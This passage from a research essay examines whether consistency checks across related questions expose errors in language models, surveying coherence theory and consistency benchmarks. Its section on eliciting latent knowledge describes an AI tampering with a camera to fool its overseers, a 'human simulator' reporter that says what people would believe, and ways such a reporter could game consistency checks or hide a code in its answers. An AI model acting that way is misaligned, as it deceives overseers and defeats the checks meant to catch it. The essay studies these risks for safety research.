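| Two suspects, each witness right only 30% of the time | 0.16 |
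| Ten suspects, both witnesses guess at random | 0.10 |

The bottom row illustrates Lewis's point that witnesses who know nothing are no more credible when they agree. The row above it is worse. With a popular misconception, for example, agreement makes an answer look better supported while making it less likely to be right.

A model's answers to linked questions can agree because they share a mistaken source. Suppose an early biographer wrongly dated the composer's death to 1871, later writers copied the date, and one of them used it to work out that she died at 51. A model trained on these books answers "1871", "51" and "not alive in 1875". The answers are consistent, but all three depend on the biographer's error. A solver that adds up their log-odds treats them as independent evidence, so it counts the same source three times.

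When answers depend on one another, passing a consistency check is weaker evidence that they are true, and the majority is a less reliable guide to which one is wrong. A failed check is still equally strong evidence of an error.

### More coherent, less probable

It is hard to define what makes one set of claims more coherent than another. Lewis called a set congruent if each claim in it becomes more probable once the rest are assumed. This is close to the mutual predictability that Wen and colleagues' search maximises, and Olsson describes a case where congruence is a poor guide to coherence. In one town, all and only the students like parties, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly any students are in their eighties. Four claims describe a murder suspect: he is a student, he likes parties, he is in his eighties and he watches birds. Each claim is certain given the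 other three, yet the first two make the last two very unlikely. A penalty for contradictions wouldn't help, because a few students are in their eighties and so the claims don't contradict each other.

Another way to measure coherence is by the probability that all the claims are true together, which is roughly what Qiu and colleagues do. Olsson rejects this measure because it ignores how far the claims agree. Suppose two witnesses both say Steve did it, while in a second pair one witness says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James". In each pair, both witnesses can be right only if Steve did it, so the two pairs get the same score, although the witnesses who name only Steve agree much more.

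Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a set of beliefs can become less probable by becoming more coherent. In their story, as Olsson retells it, a detective has good evidence, including several credible eyewitnesses, that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. But another credible witness claims to have seen Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. The beliefs now fit together better, but the detective has one more of them, and "A and B" can never be more probable than "A". If the original beliefs had a 60% chance of all being true, and the twin is 90% likely given those beliefs, the larger set has a 54% chance.

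Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replies that the goal is to have true beliefs, not a system in which every belief is true. The belief that Dunnit did it may well be more probable after the twin is discovered. Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, argues that the result doesn't count against the best-known coherence theory, Laurence BonJour's. Tomoji Shogenji would compare only sets whose individual claims are equally strong, meaning that their separate probabilities multiply to the same number. On his measure, the more coherent of two such sets is always more likely to be wholly true. Olsson doubts there is a good reason to hold this product fixed.

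Merricks's reply seems right for someone testing a model. If each of 100 answers has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, even though the set as a whole is good. But the story also shows that a speaker can remove a contradiction by adding a claim. A model asked how its composer could have died in 1871 and been alive in 1875 might answer that there were two composers with that name. Unlike the detective, who had evidence for the twin, the model may have invented the second composer.

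Bovens and Hartmann reach a more general result in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, which considers reports from independent, partly reliable witnesses. They ask whether the more coherent of two stories always deserves more belief when the witnesses are equally reliable for both stories and the stories were equally probable before anyone testified. They conclude that no ranking by coherence can guarantee this for stories of every size.

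In a simple example with two cases, three witnesses each make one claim about a suspect. In case A, before the witnesses testify, there is a 10% chance that all three claims are true and a 90% chance that exactly one is. In case B, there is a 10% chance that all three are true, a 20% chance that exactly two are, and a 70% chance that none are. Good witnesses are ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, while poor witnesses are only twice as likely. The table shows the probability that all three claims are true, given that the witnesses have made them.

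| | Good witnesses | Poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 92% | 31% |
| Case B | 83% | 35% |

The 92% figure comes from weighing 0.1 against 0.9 × 1/100, because the alternative requires two good witnesses to have each affirmed something false. The story in case A is more probable if the witnesses are good, and the story in case B is more probable if they are poor. But how well three claims fit together shouldn't depend on who reports them. Whichever story we call more coherent, some level of witness reliability makes it the less probable one. If we call them equally coherent, we have nothing left to explain why their probabilities differ.

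Olsson later reached a similar conclusion with a separate proof and took it to refute the coherence theory. Bovens and Hartmann think the result is less damaging to the theory. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they define coherence as the property that, other things being equal, raises our confidence in a set of claims when independent and partly reliable sources report them.

In an entailment web, these results apply only to scores, such as the share of links a model satisfies, and to the assumption that a higher-scoring set of answers must be more likely to be true. The proofs show only that a score doesn't have to track accuracy, so it could still do so among real models and forecasters.

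### The reporter that says what people would believe

The biographer's error was an honest mistake, but alignment researchers also worry about a model that has the right answer and gives a different one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that knows its confident answers are wrong, even though they stand up to human scrutiny. The problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such cases is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a report from the Alignment Research Center.

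In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. The danger is that the AI picks a plan that makes the diamond disappear while the camera goes on showing it. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. So the researchers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer.

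Two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator looks only at the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

They give different answers only where a person would be fooled. If the trainers sometimes mislabel cases, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

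An entailment web about a single video won't expose the human simulator. Suppose the camera has been hacked and the diamond is gone. Asked whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether a thief has taken it and whether the camera is working, the human simulator answers yes, no and yes. A person watching the video would believe the same things, so the answers are as coherent as that person's own beliefs. They satisfy any link between the questions that the person can think of, because those beliefs already account for it.

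Comparing answers across different situations is a harder test. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at two nearly identical cases in which the tampering is obvious in only one. This comparison exposes a reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on entries to a contest for solutions, contains a similar idea. A thief puts up a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". It is difficult, however, to define which situations are close. If the predictor stores the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes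 what that state represents.

Christiano and colleagues also work out a statistical check. Suppose a thief usually succeeds, but there is a 1% chance that the AI stops the theft and a separate 1% chance that it tampers with the camera. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, X, which the predictor knows raises the chance of tampering to 49%. A person can see X but not what it does, so the person still puts the chance at 1%. With X present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. Each time it does, the human simulator divides its belief equally between a foiled theft and a hacked camera, which seem equally likely to a person. Over many runs with X, the two reporters give these averages:

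| Reporter | Camera hacked | Theft foiled | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

Each answer from the human simulator looks plausible on its own, but in its reports, two events that should be unrelated almost never happen together. A person who compared enough runs could notice this.

This would catch a reporter that treats each case separately. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to play the "look consistent game", in which it starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for suspicious patterns of this kind, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. In general, if a person can write a check, a reporter with a good enough model of people can anticipate it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency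 checks alone would determine the truth. People normally also need assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories.

### The cost of keeping a false account coherent

The best reply to the sceptics is that lying consistently is difficult. An honest reporter can answer every question from the same facts, while a dishonest one has to make each false answer fit everything else it might say, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. If the trainers compare randomly chosen situations, the dishonest reporter has to account for exponentially many combinations. Christiano and colleagues think that answering honestly might then take the least computation, in which case training that penalises computation would favour it.

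They also explain how this hope could fail. To cancel the suspicious pattern with X, the bad reporter must know in which direction people are wrong about X. It could find out by running the whole predictor many times, which would take a lot of computation, but it might instead use a model only slightly better than a person's. In their example, this model is twice as large as the human one, and the predictor is a trillion times as large. Most of the errors that the slightly better model finds in human beliefs will be real, and using it repeatedly takes almost no computation compared with translating the predictor's state. They call their own argument "very far from watertight" and think there may well be a check that lets the reporter answer honestly with much less computation.

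Some contest entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could exploit this by using its answers as a code wherever people don't know the truth. Links between the questions make such a code much harder to compute, because the reporter can no longer choose each answer freely. However, the Alignment Research Center points out that some facts are hardly linked to anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A tester can leave out irrelevant questions like this. But when tampering is possible, people's observations also leave many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place.

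The argument that false accounts take more effort to keep consistent also assumes that the model has to build and maintain the false account itself, and some false accounts come ready-made. The human simulator reproduces the beliefs of the people it imitates, who already have a coherent account in which the diamond is safe. A model that dates everything in the composer's life ten years too late can stay consistent just as easily.

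The argument also applies only to a model that represents the truth and says something else. Even if lying consistently takes extra effort, a model that has learned the biographer's date needs none to stay consistent, because it works out her age from 1871 just as it would have from 1881. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell whether an error is a lie or comes from a false belief.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered examining why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator is consistent because it reports the predictor's picture of the world, which is itself consistent, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for explanations that people would accept. If someone could trace these causes inside the model, consistency that came from such a search would no longer count as evidence that the reporter is a direct translator. They were more excited about this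 approach than about any other, but couldn't yet say what a "reason" for consistency is.

Another of their proposals uses consistency to find the honest reporter. People may not know how a predictor represents diamonds, but they know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. Perhaps only one thing in the predictor's state fits all these facts, so the trainers could specify a few and use the rest as a test. This could make the direct translator simpler to describe than the human simulator, whose description must include everything a person knows about diamonds. But the human simulator's "diamond" fits those facts too, so the trainers would still need a way to exclude it.

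Christiano has also suggested an experiment that doesn't need superhuman AI. Researchers would take a model that has learned both English and French and train it to answer questions about French grammar and vocabulary correctly. For questions about tone, they would reward it only for answers that are plausible and fit the literal meaning of the sentence. Bilingual speakers could then check whether its answers about tone are true. Christiano expected this coherence training to make honest answers much more likely, because it leaves only models that tell the truth and models that bluff well. But the training may also give the model practice at bluffing.

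### A proof about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how facts in an environment cause one another, what an agent can see when it makes a decision, and what determines its reward. A fact hidden from the developers has no arrow leading to the reward, because they can't reward answers for matching something they don't observe. They define an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable. An agent that gives the evaluator's best guess is what they call an evaluation simulator, which is the same as the human simulator except that the evaluator needn't be human.

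The paper proves two main results. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others. For example, a model trained on perfectly labelled code snippets might learn to recognise either correct code or code that an engineer would call correct. These differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

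The second theorem doesn't give the probability of the bad outcome, and the proofs assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Even so, the proofs help to show what a consistency check would have to do. An honest agent and a simulator give the same answers to questions that the evaluator gets right, so comparing those answers can't separate them. The check has to include questions that the evaluator would get wrong, and the simulator must either fail it or need extra computation to pass. If honesty takes less computation than simulation, a training method that penalises computation no longer treats the two agents equally, and the second theorem doesn't apply to it. Christiano and colleagues left open whether it does.

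## Do current models still violate entailments?

Models up to spring 2026 still violate entailments, but how often strong models do so is disputed. The rate matters because a consistency check can expose errors only if the model contradicts itself. The best model on Gu and Chen's benchmark passed 97% of the question sets, while the best on ConsistencyBench, from *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, passed 47%. Both benchmarks use links as simple as a contrapositive. The reported rate depends heavily on how the testers asked the questions and what they counted as a failure.

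### An older test that strong models now pass

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025; first published December 2024) used facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of statements such as "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam". The researchers gave a model each fact along with related entries and asked it to accept or reject the fact. They tested negation, conjunction and disjunction. Under disjunction, a consistent model accepts "p or q" exactly when it accepts at least one of the two.

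In one example, Llama 2 7B violated the rule that a conjunction entails each of its parts. It accepted the statement that Brazil takes part in artistic gymnastics and that the sport was in the 2012 Olympics, but rejected the part about Brazil when asked about it alone.

Their negation test is less convincing because they negated a fact by replacing one name in it with another. Llama 2 accepted that the Golden Globe for Best Director went to *Born on the Fourth of July*, and also that it went to *Chamada a Cobrar*. They count this as a contradiction, but the same award can go to many films. Only someone who already knows that the second claim is false can tell that the model made a mistake.

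Further training raised the small models' consistency by 14% on average. For Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o, better instructions were usually enough. *LogiConBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast have since scored above 95% on these questions and on other older sets, including BeliefBank's.

### Accepting the premises and denying the conclusion

ECF-Bench, the benchmark in *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*, has 3,200 suites of questions. For the composer, a suite might contain the premises "all her nocturnes are piano pieces" and "all her piano pieces are lost", and the conclusion "all her nocturnes are lost". The model answers each in a separate query, and it violates the entailment if it affirms the premises but denies the conclusion. The suites cover propositional logic, categories and longer chains of inference, and the Z3 solver certifies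 the correct labels.

Failure rates for the seven models ranged from 17% to 58%, depending on the depth of reasoning and the type of logic. GPT-4, one of the best, had an overall rate of 18.7%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models perform.

A model avoids this kind of violation if it wrongly rejects a premise, because the link then no longer applies. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) excludes such cases from its count of valid tests. Excluding them can change the violation rate a lot. If a model affirms both premises in 60 of 100 suites and denies the conclusion in 12 of those, its violation rate is 12% of all suites but 20% of the 60 that tested the link.

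Asking GPT-4 each question several times and reminding it of the premises before asking about the conclusion cut its violation rate to 9.1%. The reminder probably helps because the model no longer has to connect facts across separate queries. This is an improvement for users, but the reminder has a drawback for testers looking for errors. As with cross-examination in a single conversation, the model can adjust its conclusion to fit a false premise.

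### Why larger sets fail more often

ConsistencyBench tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 493 sets of logically related questions. The 1,904 questions cover six categories of formal and common-sense reasoning. A model fails a set if, for example, it affirms a conditional but denies its contrapositive, or accepts each step of a chain but rejects the conclusion. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of single questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of sets. The gap between these two scores ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points across the models.

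Independent errors can produce a gap like this even if a model has no special weakness in keeping its answers consistent. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all n answers in a set are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this chance falls.

| Error rate per question | 2 questions | 4 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
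| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 17% | 69% | 47% | 23% | 5% |

The same model can therefore score very differently per pair and per set. At a 5% error rate, about 10% of pairs and 19% of sets of four contain a wrong answer.

GPT-4.1 answered 17% of ConsistencyBench questions wrong, and the sets average 3.9 questions. If its errors were independent, it would get every answer right in about 49% of sets. It scored 46.7% on sets, which is close to what its accuracy on single questions would predict if a set passes only when every answer is right.

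The figures are more encouraging for locating errors, because most of the errors didn't come in matching groups. GPT-4.1 gave about 324 wrong answers and failed about 263 sets. Each failed set must contain at least one wrong answer, so at most 61 of them can contain more than one. So at least 202 of the failed sets, or about three-quarters, had exactly one wrong answer.

The ranking is odd, however, because GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, did better than o3, which does. Perhaps some common-sense questions have debatable answers, or the reasoning models lost points for hedging. Either would make the benchmark a poor guide to which model is most coherent.

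Salla and colleagues use a more lenient rule, which requires only that answers be compatible, and it gives higher set scores. DeepSeek-R1 passed 56% of their sets before any solver-based repair. It answered 80% of questions correctly, and each set had five to eight questions, so if its errors were independent, only 17–33% of sets would have been entirely right.

### Listing every coherent set of answers

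The *LogiConBench* researchers generate their 280,000 items with a program:

1. Start with a simple statement, p. Add its negation and combinations such as "p and q" and "p or q", then expand the new statements in the same way to build a network of linked statements.
2. Pick two to five statements that are close together in the network.
3. Find the shortest set of links that joins them, and use those links to work out which combinations of true and false are possible.
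4. Turn the statements into English, with randomly chosen nouns, adjectives and verbs.

An item of this kind about the composer, instead of random words, could use the statements "she wrote operas" (A), "she wrote operas and symphonies" (B) and "she wrote operas or symphonies, or both" (C). B entails A, and A entails C, so only four of the eight combinations of true and false are possible.

| A | B | C | Possible? |
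|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Yes: she wrote both |
| True | True | False | No |
| True | False | True | Yes: only operas |
| True | False | False | No |
| False | True | True | No |
| False | True | False | No |
| False | False | True | Yes: only symphonies |
| False | False | False | Yes: neither |

The easier task is to judge whether a single row contains a contradiction. Without examples, Grok 4 Fast was right 86–94% of the time and GPT-5 about 88–90%, depending on the number of statements. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 31–35%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o probably had trouble with the instructions or the answer format as well as the logic.

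In the harder task, the model must list all the possible rows, and one missing or extra row makes the answer wrong. Even with three worked examples, GPT-5 gave the exact list for only 41% of items with two statements, 51% with three, 30% with four and 16% with five. The headline figure of 34% is the average of these. Grok 4 Fast came second with an average of 12%, and GPT-4o got almost none right.

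The 34% score measures whether GPT-5 can find every coherent set of answers, not how often it contradicts itself. An entailment web checks whether the model's own answers are consistent. A third task is closer to that check because the models write their own statements from given premises. When *LogiConBench* combined one of GPT-5's statements from each group, 83% of the combinations from two groups were consistent, but only 38% of those from five were.

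The labelling method may also introduce mistakes into the answer key. As the paper describes it, the program uses only the links that join the chosen statements, so it can miss relations outside those links. Suppose the item consists of A, B and "either she wrote no operas or she wrote symphonies". The links run from B to A, from A to its negation "she wrote no operas", and from there to the third statement. These links allow A and B to be true while the third statement is false. But if B is true, she wrote symphonies, so the third statement must also be true. A model that correctly left out this combination would be marked wrong on the item. It is unclear how many items this affects.

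Replacing the random content with common-sense or counterfactual statements made little difference to the results, because the models translated the sentences into symbols either way. The benchmark is therefore a good test of formal logic, but it is less useful for studying factual errors. A model can work out how the statements are related when they are all in one prompt, even if it knows nothing about the composer. To answer separate questions about her life, it has to recall the facts without being told that its answers must be consistent.

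### Reasoning helps with some links and hurts with others

Gu and Chen give each model 350 families of five questions, and count a family as consistent only if all five answers are right. One family starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?" It then asks whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals (yes), and adds a third negation in another version (no). These are the results, as percentages:

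| Model | First question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families but got the original question wrong in only four. In at least 135 families, it answered the original question correctly and an equivalent or opposite question incorrectly. Many of these failures probably come from misreading the sentence, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when it overlooked the word "not" in forecasting questions. Many people who know that cats are mammals would also misread a sentence with three negations in a row.

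High reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negation from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") from 92% to 20%, and the two effects cancelled out. The model had become too cautious, rather than reversing its answers. It answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, all of which had a definite answer. Without those questions, reasoning raised its score from 85.7% to 97.7%. Telling a model in the prompt to think step by step made almost no difference.

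Other scoring rules would reward that caution. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) examine a measure that adds the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation, and counts a violation only if the total exceeds 1. A model that gives 0.1 to both has no violations, although its answers give the user almost no information. Requiring the total to be exactly 1 would catch this. Any report of fewer contradictions therefore needs to include how often the model declined to answer.

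### Changing the settings, the size or the training

In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested four models on 120 pairs of related questions under six configurations, which differed in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and in whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models contradicted themselves roughly twice as often when the two questions in a pair were asked under different configurations as when both were asked under the same one.

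For a deductive pair, such a contradiction is still proof of an error, because the date of the composer's death doesn't depend on the system prompt. It might also expose an error that would go unnoticed with a fixed prompt. But some pairs were abductive, meaning they involved inferring the best explanation, and these were the most fragile. Two explanations can each be reasonable but incompatible, so a contradiction between them is weaker evidence of a mistake. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions in the deductive pairs and increased them in the abductive ones. A tester comparing two models should keep the configuration fixed, or the results will partly reflect differences between the prompts.

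Larger models are not reliably more coherent. In the 2024 study of character traits, size was somewhat correlated with coherence, but Claude 1.2 was both more accurate and more coherent than any other model tested. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from ability by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. A model can't fail by not knowing the answer, so the test measures whether its belief stays the same as the preceding text gets longer. Size alone didn't improve this kind of consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures.

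Training can considerably change how consistently the same model answers. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent answers to 18–26% of logically equivalent rewrites after supervised training on logic problems, and to 30–38% after training with two reinforcement-learning methods. A version of one of those methods designed around logical structure lowered the average inconsistency rate from about 31% to 15%. A violation rate measured on one trained version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

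### What is known about the newest models

The most recent model named in these studies is GPT-5.4, which Gu and Chen tested in April 2026. ConsistencyBench includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, while *LogiConBench* stops at GPT-5 and its contemporaries. Stronger models have come out since, and these results don't show how often they violate entailments. Newer reasoning models may well make very few mistakes on short formal puzzles, since o4-mini did well, as did GPT-5.4 outside the quantifier questions. There is much less reason to expect so few mistakes when a model has to recall facts in separate queries, which is the case that matters most for an entailment web.

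## Do confident errors contradict the model's other answers?

Some confident errors contradict the model's other answers, but what share do is much less clear, and the value of an entailment web depends mostly on that share. High violation rates on benchmarks don't establish it, because a model might contradict itself mainly on questions where it is unsure, and resampling would expose those errors anyway. A web can help most when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

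### What resampling misses

Semantic entropy is a common way to turn resampling into a score. The tester samples several answers, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten samples put the composer's death in 1871, the entropy is 0. If six say 1871 and four say 1881, it is 0.67. The higher the entropy, the more suspect the answer.

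Tan and colleagues tested this score separately on self-consistent errors, which all fifteen samples repeat, and on errors that vary between samples. The table shows the AUROC of several detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The researchers trained the probes on answers they had marked right or wrong.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
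| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors because it gives them the lowest possible score, while a few right answers vary and look more suspect. If every self-consistent error and 92% of the right answers had an entropy of zero, the AUROC would be 0.46, since ties count as half.

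This result is close to circular. The researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed, so a score based on disagreement had almost no chance of finding them. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't use agreement and still became less accurate, so self-consistent errors must resemble right answers in ways other than stability.

Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

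Althoubi found something similar when he tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. He took eight samples per problem and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, reasoning raised this chance from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. But reasoning also made errors less common. On average, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14%.

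He also found that an answer's probability can be misleading. In the smaller model, higher probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. With reasoning on, a MaxSAT solver that used these probabilities as weights would therefore favor keeping the wrong answers.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's fifty samples gave the same answer in 77% of trials. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these trials, compared with 52% of all trials, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Ding warns that a few questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the model's measured error rate.

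Resampling did much better in an audit of the small language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found that this model states a confidence of about 99% whether it is right or wrong. Agreement among five samples distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on maths problems, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the best signal from a single answer.

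In a separate test on 103 factual questions, the model was wrong on 59, always with high stated confidence. A rule that withheld answers when the samples disagreed left 29 answers, five of them wrong. It withheld about 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also about 20 of the 44 right ones.

The two sets of results are compatible because "confident" can mean either expressing certainty or giving the same answer repeatedly. Apple's model expresses certainty about everything, but most of its wrong answers change when the question is asked again. GPT-4.1's wrong answers on GPQA often stay the same. An entailment web would add little for Apple's model, since repeating the question already exposes most of its errors. It would find many more errors in GPT-4.1's case, provided that the stable ones contradict the model's other answers.

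### Rewording the question

A small change to a question can expose an error that repeating it doesn't. Ding also reordered the answer options for 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same content under every ordering on only 56% of them, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 35%. Part of the earlier agreement must have come from a bias toward certain positions in the list. Since reordering the options can't change which one is right, this check is sound and needs no knowledge of science.

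In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) check whether answers stay consistent when a question is reworded. A model writes ten questions equivalent to the original, answers each one, and judges whether each new question-answer pair means the same as the original pair. The method compares pairs because "no" to one wording can agree with "yes" to another. The suspicion score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

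In one example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime and said it was divisible by 7 and 13. But when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or whether its only factors are itself and one, the model answered yes, which is correct. An entailment web could test the model's reason as well as its verdict by including a question about the remainder when 3691 is divided by 7. The correct answer, 2, would contradict the claim that 3691 is divisible by 7.

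Zhang and colleagues' headline results come from two sets of questions for which they wrote the wrong answers themselves. Rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on prime numbers and from 0.56 to nearly 1.00 on US senators. Because GPT-3.5 was usually disagreeing with a falsehood it was given, these results don't show that its own confident errors disappear under rewording.

The other two datasets used mistakes that GPT-3.5 had actually made, and the gains were smaller. The AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. These figures include all errors, not only those that survive resampling. The benefit also shrank after about five rewordings, which suggests that if one wording fails to expose an error, the next is more likely to fail too.

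Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, worked on a similar method at the same time. They grouped answers by meaning and computed the entropy, as in semantic entropy, but reworded the question for each sample. For maths problems, they changed only the people's names. ChatGPT calculated that Tom's restaurant took $240 a week, then that Kanan's, with the same bookings and prices, took $108. The correct figure is $180, so the contradiction revealed an error, but neither answer could have corrected the other.

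The method detected GPT-4's errors better than resampling on five of the six datasets and slightly worse on the sixth, the maths dataset SVAMP. Changing a name in a question tests whether the model calculates reliably, but if its method for a step is wrong, it will usually make the same mistake with the new name.

### Asking a second model

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of a second model. Using Guanaco-33B's answers to the reworded questions raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.88 but lowered it on Natural Questions to 0.73, below the result for rewording alone. A second model helps only if it can answer questions on the subject accurately, and a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

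The newer probe on a second model, shown in the table above, needs that model to read the first model's answer only once, while earlier methods of this kind need ten to twenty extra answers per question. Tan and colleagues expected the probe to work because self-consistent errors seemed specific to each model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

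Ding found much more overlap. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their preferences for certain letters would have produced a match only 31% of the time. GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of their 14 shared errors, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12, though the Opus result could plausibly be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

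The 9.6% overlap is a share of all of one model's self-consistent errors, while the ten out of 15 is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as in the larger study, it shared about four in ten of its errors with Claude Haiku. That is still far above 9.6%, but GPQA questions have only three wrong options, and open questions allow many more wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B is also five times the size of the Qwen model and may have known more of the answers.

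Neither figure is a reliable estimate for today's best models. But the two models gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, which is enough reason not to treat answers from two companies' models as independent evidence.

### Asking what follows from the answer

Studies that put entailed questions to a model specifically about its high-confidence errors are hard to find. The closest is by Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacks the necessary fact or has it and fails to use it. Their main test works as follows:

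1. Choose two scientists with similar careers.
2. Write a short biography that fits both of them.
3. Add one fact that rules out exactly one of the two.
4. Ask the model which scientist the description fits.
5. Ask it separately about the facts that decide the matter.

In one illustration, a model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi fits the description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. If the model picks Einstein but says, when asked separately, that Einstein formulated special relativity, its two answers can't both be right.

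Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 questions. When the questions identified the candidates only by name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model answered the separate factual questions correctly. These errors contradict the model's other answers, as an entailment-web check requires.

This is the best direct evidence for entailment webs, but Hu and colleagues didn't restrict the test to errors that the model made confidently or repeated on resampling. They also designed the questions so that a familiar association would lead the model away from a fact it had learned, which makes contradictions more likely than in ordinary use.

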